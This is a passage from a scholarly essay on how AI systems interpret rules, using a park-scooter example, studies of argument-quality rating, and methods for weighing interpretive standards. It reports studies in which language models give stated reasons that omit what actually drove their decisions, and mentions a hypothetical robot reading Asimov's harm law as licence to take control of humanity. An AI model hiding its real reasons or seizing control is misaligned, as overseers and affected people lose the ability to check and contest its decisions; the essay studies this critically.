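However, the same experiment produced something like an oracle. Steging and colleagues reduced part of Dutch tort law to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. They trained three types of network on all of these cases, and two types made no mistakes. They remark that a simple lookup table would probably do as well, and using one involves no weighing of arguments. Step 2 therefore fails for a rule if someone can list and decide all its cases in advance. It is more plausible for "reasonable exceptions", whose open texture means that no such list is complete.

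Step 3 assumes that a system which weighs arguments internally can report them accurately. It might instead write new ones for publication, in which case the oracle's published arguments would not explain its verdicts.

For step 4, Licato offers no evidence about what people would accept. Juries in English and American criminal trials give no reasons, and most people accept their verdicts. A possible reply is that a jury first hears both sides argue in public. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ranks appropriate reasoning above correct prediction on the ground that reasoning makes courts legitimate. But that claim is about what people should demand of a court, so it isn't evidence of what they would accept.

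People might also trust an oracle because of its record, but a record can mislead. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, predicted the outcomes of claims in the UK Employment Tribunal from summaries of its published decisions. Judges write these decisions after they know the result, so the wording can reveal it. The researchers used a language model to pick out 200 three-word phrases that could reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to", from a list of 5,000. A program given only those phrases outperformed human experts. Programs retrained without them did almost as well as before, so the texts contained other useful signals. But someone who saw only the accuracy figures could not have told which signals a program was using, or whether they would be available before a hearing.

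### The selfish officer

Licato considers the objection that people often act without a justification in mind. He imagines a law enforcement officer defending an action before an oversight committee. The officer argues that the law, properly read, allowed it, and the committee agrees. Then a device that reads past brain states shows that the officer had no such argument in mind at the time, but acted out of selfishness and the action happened to be lawful.

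Licato thinks the committee would still clear the human officer because he did the right thing, even though he did it for the wrong reasons, but it might send him for retraining. Licato would judge a robot officer the same way, except that engineers would adjust its program so that it considered whether its actions were lawful.

This seems right about the past action. But the committee must also decide whether to send the officer back on patrol, and for that his motive matters more than his argument. The next time the law and his interests diverge, he will probably follow his interests. The same concern applies to the robot, and the committee cannot tell what to adjust in the robot's program unless it knows what produced the action.

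The motive can affect whether a decision was lawful. In many legal systems, a court can set aside an official's discretionary decision if the official made it for an improper purpose. The park rule leaves exceptions to the robot's discretion. If the robot admitted the scooters because its manufacturer also makes scooters, the residents would have grounds for complaint even if there were a sound argument for admitting the scooters.

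### Candour in judges

Legal theorists call the process by which a judge reaches a decision "discovery" and the argument for the decision "justification". If the two are entirely separate, it does not matter that a decision began as a hunch, as long as the published argument is sound. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, argues that writers use each word in more than one sense, which confuses the debate over how strict the separation should be.

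Two judges may each start with a hunch about how to decide a case and only later find the argument they publish. The first would have given up her hunch if she had found no good argument for it, so her decision depended on the argument. The second would have kept his hunch regardless and collected arguments only for show.

The usual view is that judges owe the public some honesty about their reasons. Schwartzman starts from the presumption that they should not say anything they believe to be false or seriously misleading. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) he distinguishes this from full candour, arguing that judges who sincerely believe the justifications they publish have done enough for their decisions to be legitimate, although it may be desirable to disclose more. Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, similarly separates minimal obligations, which a judge is highly culpable for breaching,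 from ideals that even the best judges do not fully meet.

In *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning*, Hageman defends a weaker requirement, that a judge with an extralegal motive needs a legal justification for the decision but need not disclose the motive. Some accounts claim, for example, that Chief Justice John Roberts voted to uphold a central part of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, out of concern for his own legacy and the Supreme Court's. One reason for not requiring disclosure is that it might lead other judges to think such motives are normal. But if the judge does not disclose the motive, the losing side does not learn which concern it would have had to argue against.

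Judges may not know their own reasons, either. *Beyond Candor* (Altman 1990) suggests that this could be useful, because judges who wrongly believe that they almost always just follow the law may follow it more closely when their self-esteem depends on keeping that belief. Nobody has shown that a language model is under this pressure. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to believe its own argument, so researchers instead test whether its answers change as one would expect from its stated reasons.

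### Tests of language models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for features of a case that influence a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. They had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students, and write out their reasoning. They created pairs of applications that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They reported a feature if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

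Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified the rejection by treating the applicant's debt relative to income as an insurmountable problem, and the approval by saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Either justification might look cogent to someone who had not seen the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

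These effects are small, and most decisions did not depend on the hidden feature. A rewritten application may also differ in more ways than the researchers intended, although they discarded 42% of the candidate features for that reason. When they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, their method detected 85% of the planted biases.

Stated reasons can be incomplete and still informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, for instance whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible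 improvement that the explanation delivers:

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Here *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has produced 0.3 of the possible improvement. The 18 models' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 7,000 pairs of questions.

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One such case was a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

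Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful for prediction, which the researchers take as evidence that a model has some information about how it decides that other models lack. But the substitutes scored about nine-tenths as high, so most of the predictive value came from information that a capable outsider could supply.

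None of the questions asked a model to interpret a rule. The average score was 0.43 for questions about diabetes and 0.06 for moral dilemmas. Deciding what counts as an "ethical reason" for an exception seems closer to the moral dilemmas. Other experiments, reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), suggest that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but that faithfulness also depends on the task.

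### Appeal, correction and later decisions

Someone who appeals usually attacks the stated argument. If the model rejected the application because of the borrower's religion but cited a debt figure, the borrower may prove the figure wrong only for the model to reject the application again and give a different reason. This can continue however many of the stated reasons the borrower disproves.

Correction raises a similar problem. When a premise turns out to be false, reviewers can use the saved arguments to check whether the interpretation is still justified. But they can tell from those arguments whether the system would now decide differently only if the arguments determined the original decision.

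Later applicants also rely on stated reasons, but the reason recorded for Group 1 protects Group 2 only if the robot actually decides for the reasons it records. The association can check this by changing only the fact that the stated reason relies on. For example, it could describe Group 1's charity picnic to the robot as a birthday party. If the robot still admits the scooters, charity was probably not the real reason.

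Even a true reason may be of little use to the person who receives it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family refused public housing because its assets exceed $100,000. The family also owns a suitable home, which alone disqualifies it. Google's Gemma-4-12B, asked to explain the refusal, mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again. Acting on an explanation can work only if the explanation cites, for each independent reason for the refusal, at least one fact that the applicant can change.

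Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations that 20 models gave for decisions under seven sets of exact rules. When a refusal had several reasons, the share of explanations that could help the applicant ranged from 23% for the worst model to 99% for the best. AI judges that were asked whether the stated reasons were correct approved nearly all the explanations. A strong AI judge noticed the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The standard prompt asked for only two to four sentences, which may have encouraged omissions. Asking for every applicable rule helped. The task would be harder for open-textured rules, because no program can calculate the complete list of reasons.

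### A sixth standard

A good reason not to add faithfulness to Licato's five standards is that they apply to arguments, and an argument is no less cogent because the person who offers it has another motive. If two robots print the same argument for admitting the scooters and only one decided on that basis, the residents have equally good reason to accept the exception in both cases. Faithfulness concerns how an argument relates to the system that gave it, so readers cannot judge it from the argument alone.

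A defender of a sixth standard could reply that consistency and attention to future cases already depend on more than the text, since an argument gives later groups guidance only if the robot will act on it. This shows that the robot must follow its published reasons. But it could follow them even if it had first reached the decision in some other way, as the judge who tests her hunch does.

Faithfulness therefore makes more sense as a requirement for the system than as a standard for its arguments, and how strict the requirement should be depends on who makes the decision. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for possible readings of a clause can use a good argument however the chatbot produced it, because she will decide for herself. The guard robot acts on its own verdicts, so the association needs to know that a verdict would change if the argument for it failed.

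## How the quality of interpretive arguments is measured

To know whether the argument for a verdict has failed, the association needs a way to tell good arguments from bad ones. No instrument can measure the quality of an argument the way a sound meter measures the noise of a scooter, so researchers ask people, and more recently language models, to score arguments, and then check how closely the scores agree. They have mostly used posts from online debates, so their results apply only partly to arguments about rules.

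### A rating study step by step

Licato took three of his standards from a taxonomy by Wachsmuth and colleagues, which came with a set of rated arguments. The set contains 320 posts from debate websites on 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. For each side of each issue, it includes the five posts that people had found most convincing in an earlier study and five others that covered a range of lower quality.

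Seven of the researchers first tried the task on 20 other comments and hardly agreed with one another. They discussed the results, rewrote their instructions and left the main job to three members of the group. These three experts first decided whether each post contained an argument, and all three agreed that 304 did. They then scored each argument from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 15 dimensions: cogency, persuasiveness, reasonableness, 11 narrower qualities such as clarity, and overall quality.

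Two raters who give almost every post a 2 will often agree without having judged anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from assigning the same scores at random. If the raters disagree half as much as expected by chance, alpha is 0.5. On an ordered scale, scores of 1 and 3 count as a larger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2.

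In the trial, alpha was at most 0.22. In the main study it ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. These figures overstate agreement among all three experts, because each describes only the two who agreed most on that dimension. At least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension, but three people picking scores at random would do so in 78% of cases.

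The experts could differ widely in their scores. They gave one post in favour of banning plastic bottles 3, 1 and 2 for persuasiveness, although two of them gave it top marks overall.

The posts were also weak at rebutting counterarguments. Only one of the 304 got the top score for it, and 231 got the lowest. Judges normally answer the losing side in their opinions, and raters who learned the scale on debate posts might give top marks to any judge who did so. The scores would then not separate good rebuttals from poor ones.

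### More raters and simpler questions

Experts are scarce, so a follow-up study, *Argumentation Quality Assessment* by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, tested whether lay people could do the same work. The researchers paid 102 online workers to rate the 304 arguments, with ten ratings for each. They split each argument's ratings into two groups of five and compared each group's average with the experts' scores. For cogency, alpha was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other. For persuasiveness, it was 0.27 and −0.06. A negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. If the homeowners' association asked five residents to rate the robot's arguments, the scores could depend heavily on which five it asked.

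The researchers concluded that raters needed either a simpler task or stricter guidelines. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) tried to simplify the task. After 14 trials with four trained linguists, they cut the 15 scores to four, one for each of the three standards and one for overall quality. They turned the narrower qualities into questions for raters to keep in mind, such as whether the author's reasons are believable. The resulting collection, GAQCorpus, contains 5,285 rated arguments from debate forums, restaurant reviews and the law and ethics pages of a question-and-answer website.

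The table shows alpha for both projects. Every row except the first compares the average score of a group of lay raters with the average score of experts.

| Ratings compared | Cogency | Persuasiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two closest experts, 304 debate posts | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Lay raters and experts, same posts | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Lay raters and experts, 200 of those posts, simplified task | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
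| Lay raters and linguists, new debate posts | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Lay raters and linguists, law and ethics answers | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Lay raters and linguists, restaurant reviews | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The simpler task clearly helped on the old posts, but the gain did not carry over to new debate posts. Agreement was much higher on the law and ethics answers, which are the closest of the three to interpretive arguments. But these answers are opinions on matters such as whether courts should try juveniles as adults, and few interpret the words of a rule.

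Some raters disagreed because they understood the argument differently. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) quotes an ironic post defending censorship on the ground that otherwise "Our Leader's beliefs could be challenged". Three linguists gave it 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for persuasiveness. The one who gave it a 1 missed the irony, while the one who gave it a 5 thought the irony made it effective. Raters of interpretive arguments have to interpret both the rule and the argument about it, so they can differ over either.

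### Three standards or one impression

If raters can tell the three standards apart, a post should sometimes score high on one and low on another. This rarely happened in the 2017 data. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Persuasiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
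| Persuasiveness | | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Reasonableness | | | 0.86 |

Wachsmuth and colleagues calculated these figures for each expert separately and then averaged them, so they show how closely one person's scores go together. The correlation between cogency and persuasiveness was 0.81, while agreement between two experts on cogency had an alpha of 0.44. Correlation and alpha are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an expert's cogency score predicted the same expert's persuasiveness score better than it predicted a colleague's cogency score. Psychologists call this pattern a halo effect, in which a rater forms a general opinion and lets it influence each score.

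The follow-up study supports the same conclusion. It used 736 pairs of posts for which other people had already chosen the more convincing post. The experts' persuasiveness scores predicted those choices only as well as the cogency scores did (a rank correlation of 0.59 for both) and slightly worse than the reasonableness scores did (0.63), although persuasiveness should have been the best predictor.

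However, some of the overlap comes from the definitions. An argument with believable premises will usually persuade more people, and the taxonomy defines reasonableness partly in terms of the other two standards. The experts also distinguished between some of the narrower qualities. For instance, clarity and emotional appeal had a correlation of only 0.14, which would be surprising if the experts had formed one overall judgment of each argument and repeated it for every quality.

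The length of the posts may also explain some of the overlap. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* trained simple programs to predict the experts' average scores from features of the text. A program that used only measures of length, such as word and sentence counts, predicted reasonableness and overall quality better than programs that used the vocabulary or signs of evidence. Longer posts have more room for reasons and replies, so length may partly reflect quality. But a rater who is impressed by length itself will raise all three scores.

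Ordinary debate posts are also a poor test because they rarely separate the standards as clearly as the treasurer's announcement that the city had banned scooters, which was persuasive but had a false premise. Researchers could show that argument to two groups of raters and tell only one group that the ban does not exist. The informed group should rate the argument as less cogent, but both groups should give similar estimates of how well it would persuade residents who don't know the truth. If the informed group's estimate of persuasiveness were also lower, its raters would be giving one overall impression instead of judging the two qualities separately.

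Until someone runs such a test, users should be cautious about claims that one system is more reasonable and another more cogent. Small differences between the scores may mean very little, but the scores can still separate arguments people generally like from those they don't.

### Language models as raters

Models can rate thousands of arguments cheaply, and *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* treated models as extra raters alongside people. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks. Nine of the tasks concern argument quality, and they include rating posts from the 2017 study and GAQCorpus.

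The researchers tested 11 models and found quality the hardest skill to assess. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, after seeing four examples of each task. Its F1 score was 0.477 for quality, compared with 0.664 for assessing an argument's perspective, such as whether it is for or against a proposal. Model size made little difference to quality scores. With no examples, the larger versions of a model scored at most about 0.06 higher than the smaller ones, and in two families the larger version scored lower.

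When the researchers trained open models on the 2017 ratings, the best scored 0.562. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 without that training. All these models predate 2026, and newer ones may do better.

These tasks score a model by how well it matches human ratings, so a model can score low without judging arguments badly. In the 2017 data, one of the three experts matched the majority scores less closely than a simple text-based program did on five of the 15 dimensions, even though that expert's own votes counted towards the majority. A model that judged quality perfectly would also disagree with many of the ratings. A high score would show that a model predicts these raters well, perhaps including their preference for long posts.

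### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley–Terry model

Many people find it easier to choose the better of two arguments than to give one argument a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each argument *i* a positive strength γ*ᵢ* and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* is:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*)

Suppose people compare three arguments for admitting the charity scooters. The argument from purpose beats the argument from history in 15 of 20 comparisons, so it is three times as strong. History beats the speed-limit analogy in 20 of 30, so it is twice as strong. If the analogy has strength 1, history has strength 2 and purpose has strength 6. The model predicts that purpose would beat the analogy in about 86% of comparisons, or 6/(6 + 1), even though nobody has compared those two directly.

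The predictions depend only on the ratios between the strengths, so strengths of 60, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions as strengths of 6, 2 and 1. A high score therefore does not show that an argument is good, since all three arguments could be terrible.

The model also assumes that an argument has the same strength whichever argument it is compared with, which is doubtful for interpretive arguments. For example, the argument from redundancy is a strong reply to the claim that only urgent reasons justify an exception, because it shows that this claim would make the word "ethical" almost redundant. But it is a weak reply to the claim that the picnic would spoil the residents' afternoon. If argument A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the model gives the three equal strength, so its scores don't show the circular pattern, which a lawyer would most want to see.

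*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* used the method to compare 12 open models with people. People had made 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. For each pair, a worker had chosen the better argument, or a tie, on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The models judged the same pairs three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

The best model, Llama-70B from Meta, matched the human choice 53% of the time, compared with 36% for random guessing and 47% for always choosing the first argument. The study also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama and calls it moderate. Kappa should be about 0 for random guesses, but the study's random guesses scored 0.286, so the percentages are easier to interpret.

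The model does somewhat better when judged by its rankings. Llama's Bradley–Terry scores correlated with the human scores at 0.473, compared with 0.103 for always choosing the first argument. Many individually unreliable choices can together produce a useful ranking. A homeowners' association could therefore use such a model to sort a hundred arguments into rough order, but not to decide which of the top two is better.

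Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Llama is nearly as good as a person if people agree with one another only 55% of the time on such pairs, but far worse if they agree 80% of the time. No more than 7.75% of any model's labels changed between runs, but a consistent model can still repeat the same mistake every time. Two of the 12 models favoured whichever argument came second, and a similar weakness made AI judges change their verdicts when the parties swapped places.

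Llama's correlations with people were almost identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, at 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469. This could be because both the model and the workers relied on one general impression, but checking that would require comparing the three rankings with each other.

### Expert rubrics

Besides giving an interpretive argument a general mark, a lawyer can grade it with a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain. Law teachers often grade exam answers this way. For the scooter dispute, a rubric might award one point each for quoting the current wording of the rule, noticing that "ethical" and "emergency" reasons are separate grounds, giving the rule's purpose, and answering the worry about consistent enforcement.

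A rubric measures how fully an argument covers the relevant points and identifies definite errors. For example, the argument that scooters are plainly "motorized vehicles" would lose a point for quoting an old version of the rule, an error that an audience could easily overlook.

A scoring rubric can miss an argument that its author did not foresee. If the robot suggested that the riders switch off their engines at the gate and push their scooters to the picnic, the suggestion might end the dispute but earn no points. Adding up points also misrepresents how reasons combine, because a system that mentions all four matters in passing scores higher than one that makes a decisive case on the exception clause alone.

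Some items on the list are themselves open-textured. For example, graders may disagree about whether a reply "answers" an objection. Requiring only that the reply mention the objection can increase agreement, but then a useless reply also earns the point. High agreement between graders is therefore a good sign only if the items still describe what makes an argument good.

The question put to the grader matters as well, as it did for the AI judges in the public housing study.

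### Comparison with court decisions

An evaluator can give the system the facts of a decided court case and check whether it reaches the court's result. This test is easy to repeat over thousands of cases. Researchers don't have to write the answers, which come from judges with the authority to decide the cases.

But it measures only whether the system reached the court's verdict. If a court had let the scooters in, a system that reached the same verdict because the riders were polite would get full marks. A good argument for the losing side would get none, even if it had convinced two of the court's five judges. The predictions of Employment Tribunal outcomes also showed that a program can match verdicts by picking up phrases written after the judge had decided. A language model may match them by remembering a published case.

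Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by comparing the system's reasons with those in the judgment. This shows whether the system found the considerations that the court thought important. But it also penalises any good argument that the court did not mention, perhaps because neither party raised it. Including arguments from dissenting opinions and the parties' submissions would make the comparison fairer, though someone would still have to judge how good each argument was.

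When no single answer is correct, agreement with a court is best read as evidence of what that court would accept. This evidence is valuable to a lawyer preparing an appeal but less useful to the homeowners' association, because a court may never have considered its rule.

### Human juries

An evaluator without an answer key can also have a panel of people hear both sides and vote. The panel can respond to arguments that nobody anticipated and weigh them against each other, which is hard to do well with a rubric.

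A small panel gives a noisy result. If 12 jurors voted by tossing coins, they would split 7–5 or more unevenly about 77% of the time, so a 7–5 vote is hardly evidence that one argument is better. They would split 10–2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time. These figures assume independent votes, but real jurors discuss a case first, and one forceful speaker may change several votes. An evaluator should therefore record the jurors' opinions before and after the discussion.

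Legal training does not remove the difficulty, as the low agreement between the two law graduates who compared AI advocates' arguments suggests.

Even a unanimous jury mainly measures how persuasive an argument is, since the residents who believed the treasurer were also unanimous. Evaluators can give jurors a fact-check and ask them separately about the premises, objections and result, but jurors' overall impression of the argument may still influence each answer (the halo effect).

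### Precedent and future cases

None of ArgBench's nine quality tasks scores an argument's consistency with precedent or its consequences for future cases. The 15 dimensions of the 2017 taxonomy do not include these qualities either. In five of the ArgBench tasks, a model ranks or rates arguments, premises or conclusions. The other four concern controversy, reasonableness, and whether and how to improve a claim. Ajjour and colleagues describe ArgBench as the most comprehensive benchmark of its kind, but it covers argumentation in general, so a specialised legal benchmark could still score these qualities.

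Some legal studies come close to measuring whether a model's reasons are consistent with precedent. The tests of three-step arguments from cases checked how accurately models used the precedents they were given. A model could pass these checks and still give a reason that contradicts another decision it was not shown. The classifier trained on Czech judgments finds appeals to case law but does not grade them.

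Part of this standard could be scored without raters. If people have agreed on the factors in each case, a program that applies Horty's reason model can check whether a new decision and its stated reason contradict the earlier ones. The program could detect a contradiction if the robot refused the second charity group merely for being loud, but it could not determine whether the list of factors was right or whether a common principle justified both decisions.

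Researchers could measure how much guidance an argument gives for future cases by showing ten people a proposed ground for exceptions and 20 invented applications, asking which applications the ground covers, and calculating the agreement between their answers as alpha. "Worthy causes may exceed the limit" would probably get a low value, and "registered charities may exceed the limit by 0.1 dB once a year" a high one. In most rating studies, disagreement makes the scores less trustworthy, but here it would show that the argument gives little guidance.

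This test would favour clear grounds, even bad ones. The ground "Nobody gets an exception" would get almost perfect agreement, and so would a ground that let 40 charities hold a noisy picnic each summer. Researchers could count the noisy days each ground permits, but the residents would have to judge how many are too many.

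## How the standards conflict and how they can be combined

Even with accurate scores for every argument, the guard robot could face a hard choice, because the argument that does best on one standard may do badly on another. Licato wants a system to maximize all five standards jointly. That is straightforward only if one argument is at least as good as the others on every standard, which is unlikely in the case of the charity scooters.

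### Conflicts in the scooter case

The riders' comparison with a driver going 75.1 mph is easy to grasp, and most residents who drive would probably like it, but it does little to show that there is an ethical reason for an exception. The argument from redundancy, that "ethical" must add something to "emergency", bears directly on the exception clause, but almost anyone who isn't a lawyer would find it dull. If the robot has one minute to explain its decision to an annoyed resident, it has to choose between a persuasive argument and a more cogent one. If it offers both, a resident who notices that the comparison is weak may also stop trusting the other argument.

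Consistency with precedent can conflict with attention to future cases. Suppose the robot admitted an earlier group and recorded "charity" as its only reason. Under Horty's reason model, it must then admit every later charity whose only drawback is noise, and 40 local charities could each claim a day. The robot cannot both follow its precedent and protect the residents from a summer of noise. A system that considers future cases when it first chooses a reason will face this conflict less often, but it may still inherit precedents from less careful people.

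Specialists and the public may also accept different arguments. An acoustician might defend the riders by arguing that an ordinary sound meter has a margin of error of more than 0.1 dB, so the robot has not shown that any scooter exceeds the limit. Many residents would think this was an excuse and might prefer the simpler argument that nobody can hear a difference of 0.1 dB. The acoustician would reject that argument because ten scooters together are much louder than one. Licato tests cogency on people with an interest in the interpretation and reasonableness on a general audience. If the interested person is the association's noise consultant, the argument about the meter could score high on cogency and low on reasonableness.

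A complete argument may also be too long to convince anyone. Licato lists six arguments for making an exception for the scooters and five against, and a full defence of either decision would have to deal with all eleven, but a rider waiting at the gate wants a two-sentence explanation.

Adding reasons can even make an argument easier to defeat. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015), a thesis on formal argument, discusses turning a list of reasons into a deduction of the form "if all of these are true, the conclusion follows". A critic then needs to refute only one reason. If six reasons each have a 90% chance of surviving criticism, independently of one another, the chance that all six survive is only 53%. If any one of them would be enough alone, the argument will almost certainly survive. An AI system therefore has to make clear whether its reasons work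 together or separately, which takes more words.

The robot can ease this conflict by giving a short answer at the gate and keeping the full argument in its log. The short answer must include the reason that decided the matter. Otherwise, a rider who refutes the short answer will not have refuted the argument behind the decision.

### Weighted sums, minimum thresholds and strict priority

Resolving conflicts like these requires a way to combine the standards. Suppose the robot refused a similar charity ride last month. Argument A, for admitting the scooters, appeals to the residents' enjoyment of the picnic but does not explain why this group deserves better treatment than the last one. Argument B, for turning them away, relies on the earlier refusal. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

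| Standard | Argument A (admit) | Argument B (refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 6 | 7 |
| Reasonableness | 7 | 6 |
| Persuasiveness | 9 | 4 |
| Consistency with precedent and norms | 3 | 8 |
| Attention to future cases | 5 | 6 |
| Total with equal weights | 30 | 31 |
| Total if persuasiveness counts double | 39 | 35 |

A **weighted sum** multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights B wins by one point, and if persuasiveness counts double A wins by four. B leads by 27 to 21 on the other four standards, and A leads by 5 on persuasiveness, so A wins if the weight *w* on persuasiveness satisfies 5*w* > 6, or *w* > 1.2. Whether the scooters are admitted can therefore depend on whether persuasiveness counts 1.1 or 1.3 times as much as each of the other standards, a choice few people could justify.

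The scores are as uncertain as the weights. Human raters often differ by a point or more, and one extra point for A on any standard would produce a tie. Raters' scores for cogency, reasonableness and persuasiveness also tend to rise and fall together, so an equally weighted sum may count one general impression three times.

A more serious problem is that a sum lets a high score on one standard make up for any failure on another. Suppose the city had banned scooters from every park, so that A scored 0 for consistency, but A scored 10 for persuasiveness. If persuasiveness counted double, A would still win by 38 to 35, and the robot would admit the scooters illegally.

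A **minimum threshold**, or floor, prevents this. If an argument must score at least 4 for consistency, A is rejected whatever its other merits. Floors suit faults that other merits can't offset, such as an invented authority or a conflict with a higher law. Heydari and Leowald give an example from constitutional law, where a court balancing several rights must discuss every right affected. An argument that ignores one of them fails this requirement, however well it treats the others. A program can check some such requirements more reliably than it can score an argument out of 10.

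But a floor on a numerical score is another arbitrary cutoff. With one more point for consistency, A would pass and tie with B at 31. A floor of 5 on every standard would exclude both arguments, since B scores only 4 for persuasiveness, and the robot would still have to decide what to do about the scooters. Floors also provide no way to choose between the arguments that pass.

Under **strict priority**, the robot compares arguments on the most important standard and considers the next one only if there is a tie. If cogency comes first, B wins 7 to 6, and A's large lead on persuasiveness does not count. If reasonableness comes first, A wins 7 to 6. Because the two arguments do not tie on any standard, whoever chooses the most important standard also decides the case.

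One could instead treat a one-point gap as a tie, which would be sensible given how much raters disagree. A and B would then tie on cogency, reasonableness and attention to future cases. The result would depend on whether persuasiveness or consistency ranked higher, since those are the standards on which the two arguments really differ.

Ranking the types of interpretive argument in strict order of priority can lead to a seriously wrong reading of a rule. Licato imagines a robot that reads Isaac Asimov's law against letting humans come to harm as an order to take control of humanity. He lists two arguments for this reading and six against, and expects the arguments against to win under any rational method of weighing them. But the only argument he lists under "larger purpose" favours taking control, on the ground that it would prevent immeasurable harms. A method that always put larger purpose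 first would therefore support the robot's reading. One could call such a method irrational, but that assumes a view about how much larger purpose should count.

Lawyers exclude some interpretive arguments and rank the rest by priorities that allow exceptions. In Araszkiewicz's model, an argument is relatively strong if no rule about the order of interpretation excludes it and the accepted priorities favour it by default. A permitted argument that the priorities don't favour is also relatively strong if there are reasons to give it more weight than the arguments they do favour. The association could apply its five standards in a similar way, by excluding arguments that break a higher rule or rely on false premises, ranking the rest by cogency, and letting the robot depart from that ranking if it gives a reason. The robot would still have to use judgment, but a resident could see where it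 had done so.

### Who may set the weights

Researchers have no agreed test of a correct interpretation, which makes it hard to find the right weights by trying different values until the system interprets rules correctly. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), many scholars instead compare an interpretive method's answers with the most common answer in a large survey, while others use judges' written opinions or patterns of word use in large collections of text.

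The weights would probably depend on the choice of benchmark. Surveys record what people accept, so weights chosen to match them would tend to favour persuasiveness. Judges have to follow precedent, so weights chosen to match their opinions would tend to favour consistency. The association would have to decide what it cared about before choosing a benchmark.

The manufacturer could set the weights, since it understands the system best, but it has no authority over the park, and its settings might apply to many other parks with different needs. The association has a better claim because it made the rule and the residents can hold it responsible. Even so, it should not be able to lower the minimum for compliance with city law. It should also choose the weights before it knows which groups will apply. Otherwise it could raise the weight on persuasiveness to 1.3 to admit a popular group, then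 lower it again to turn away an unpopular one. The robot could also adjust the weights to favor a particular result if it chose them case by case, which is a reason not to let it.

Publishing the weights would help, but numbers can make a contestable choice look mechanical. In a chapter on textualism, Britt makes a similar complaint about *Reading Law*, a 2012 book that the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia co-wrote. Britt contends that *Reading Law* presents its method as if rules determined the result, when the method depends on practical reasoning, and that this encourages judges to hide their reasoning behind simplistic rules. A resident who learns only that the scooters won by 39 to 35 has no reasoning to dispute, but if the robot explains that it put the residents' enjoyment above last month's decision, the resident can object that this was unfair to last month's group.

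### Minimal defeasibility as a procedure

Licato does not propose a formula for combining scores. He wants an AI system to improve its arguments by exposing them to attack, with the aim of reaching minimal defeasibility, where the fewest and weakest attacks remain. His description amounts to this procedure:

1. State the argument.
2. Find the strongest attacks on it.
3. Answer the attacks, or revise the argument so that they no longer succeed.
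4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop when time, computing power or information runs out.
6. Act on the interpretation with the least defeasible arguments. If two are about equally defeasible, choose the one that the primary stakeholders would accept.

Licato calls them "shareholders" and gives the system's owners, the general public, legal agencies and ethics committees as examples.

His model for the attacks is a trial, where each side concentrates on its own case and a judge or jury considers both. He draws support from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think human reasoning evolved for argument in small groups. On their theory, people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe and poor at finding flaws in it, so they reason better when somebody else attacks their views.

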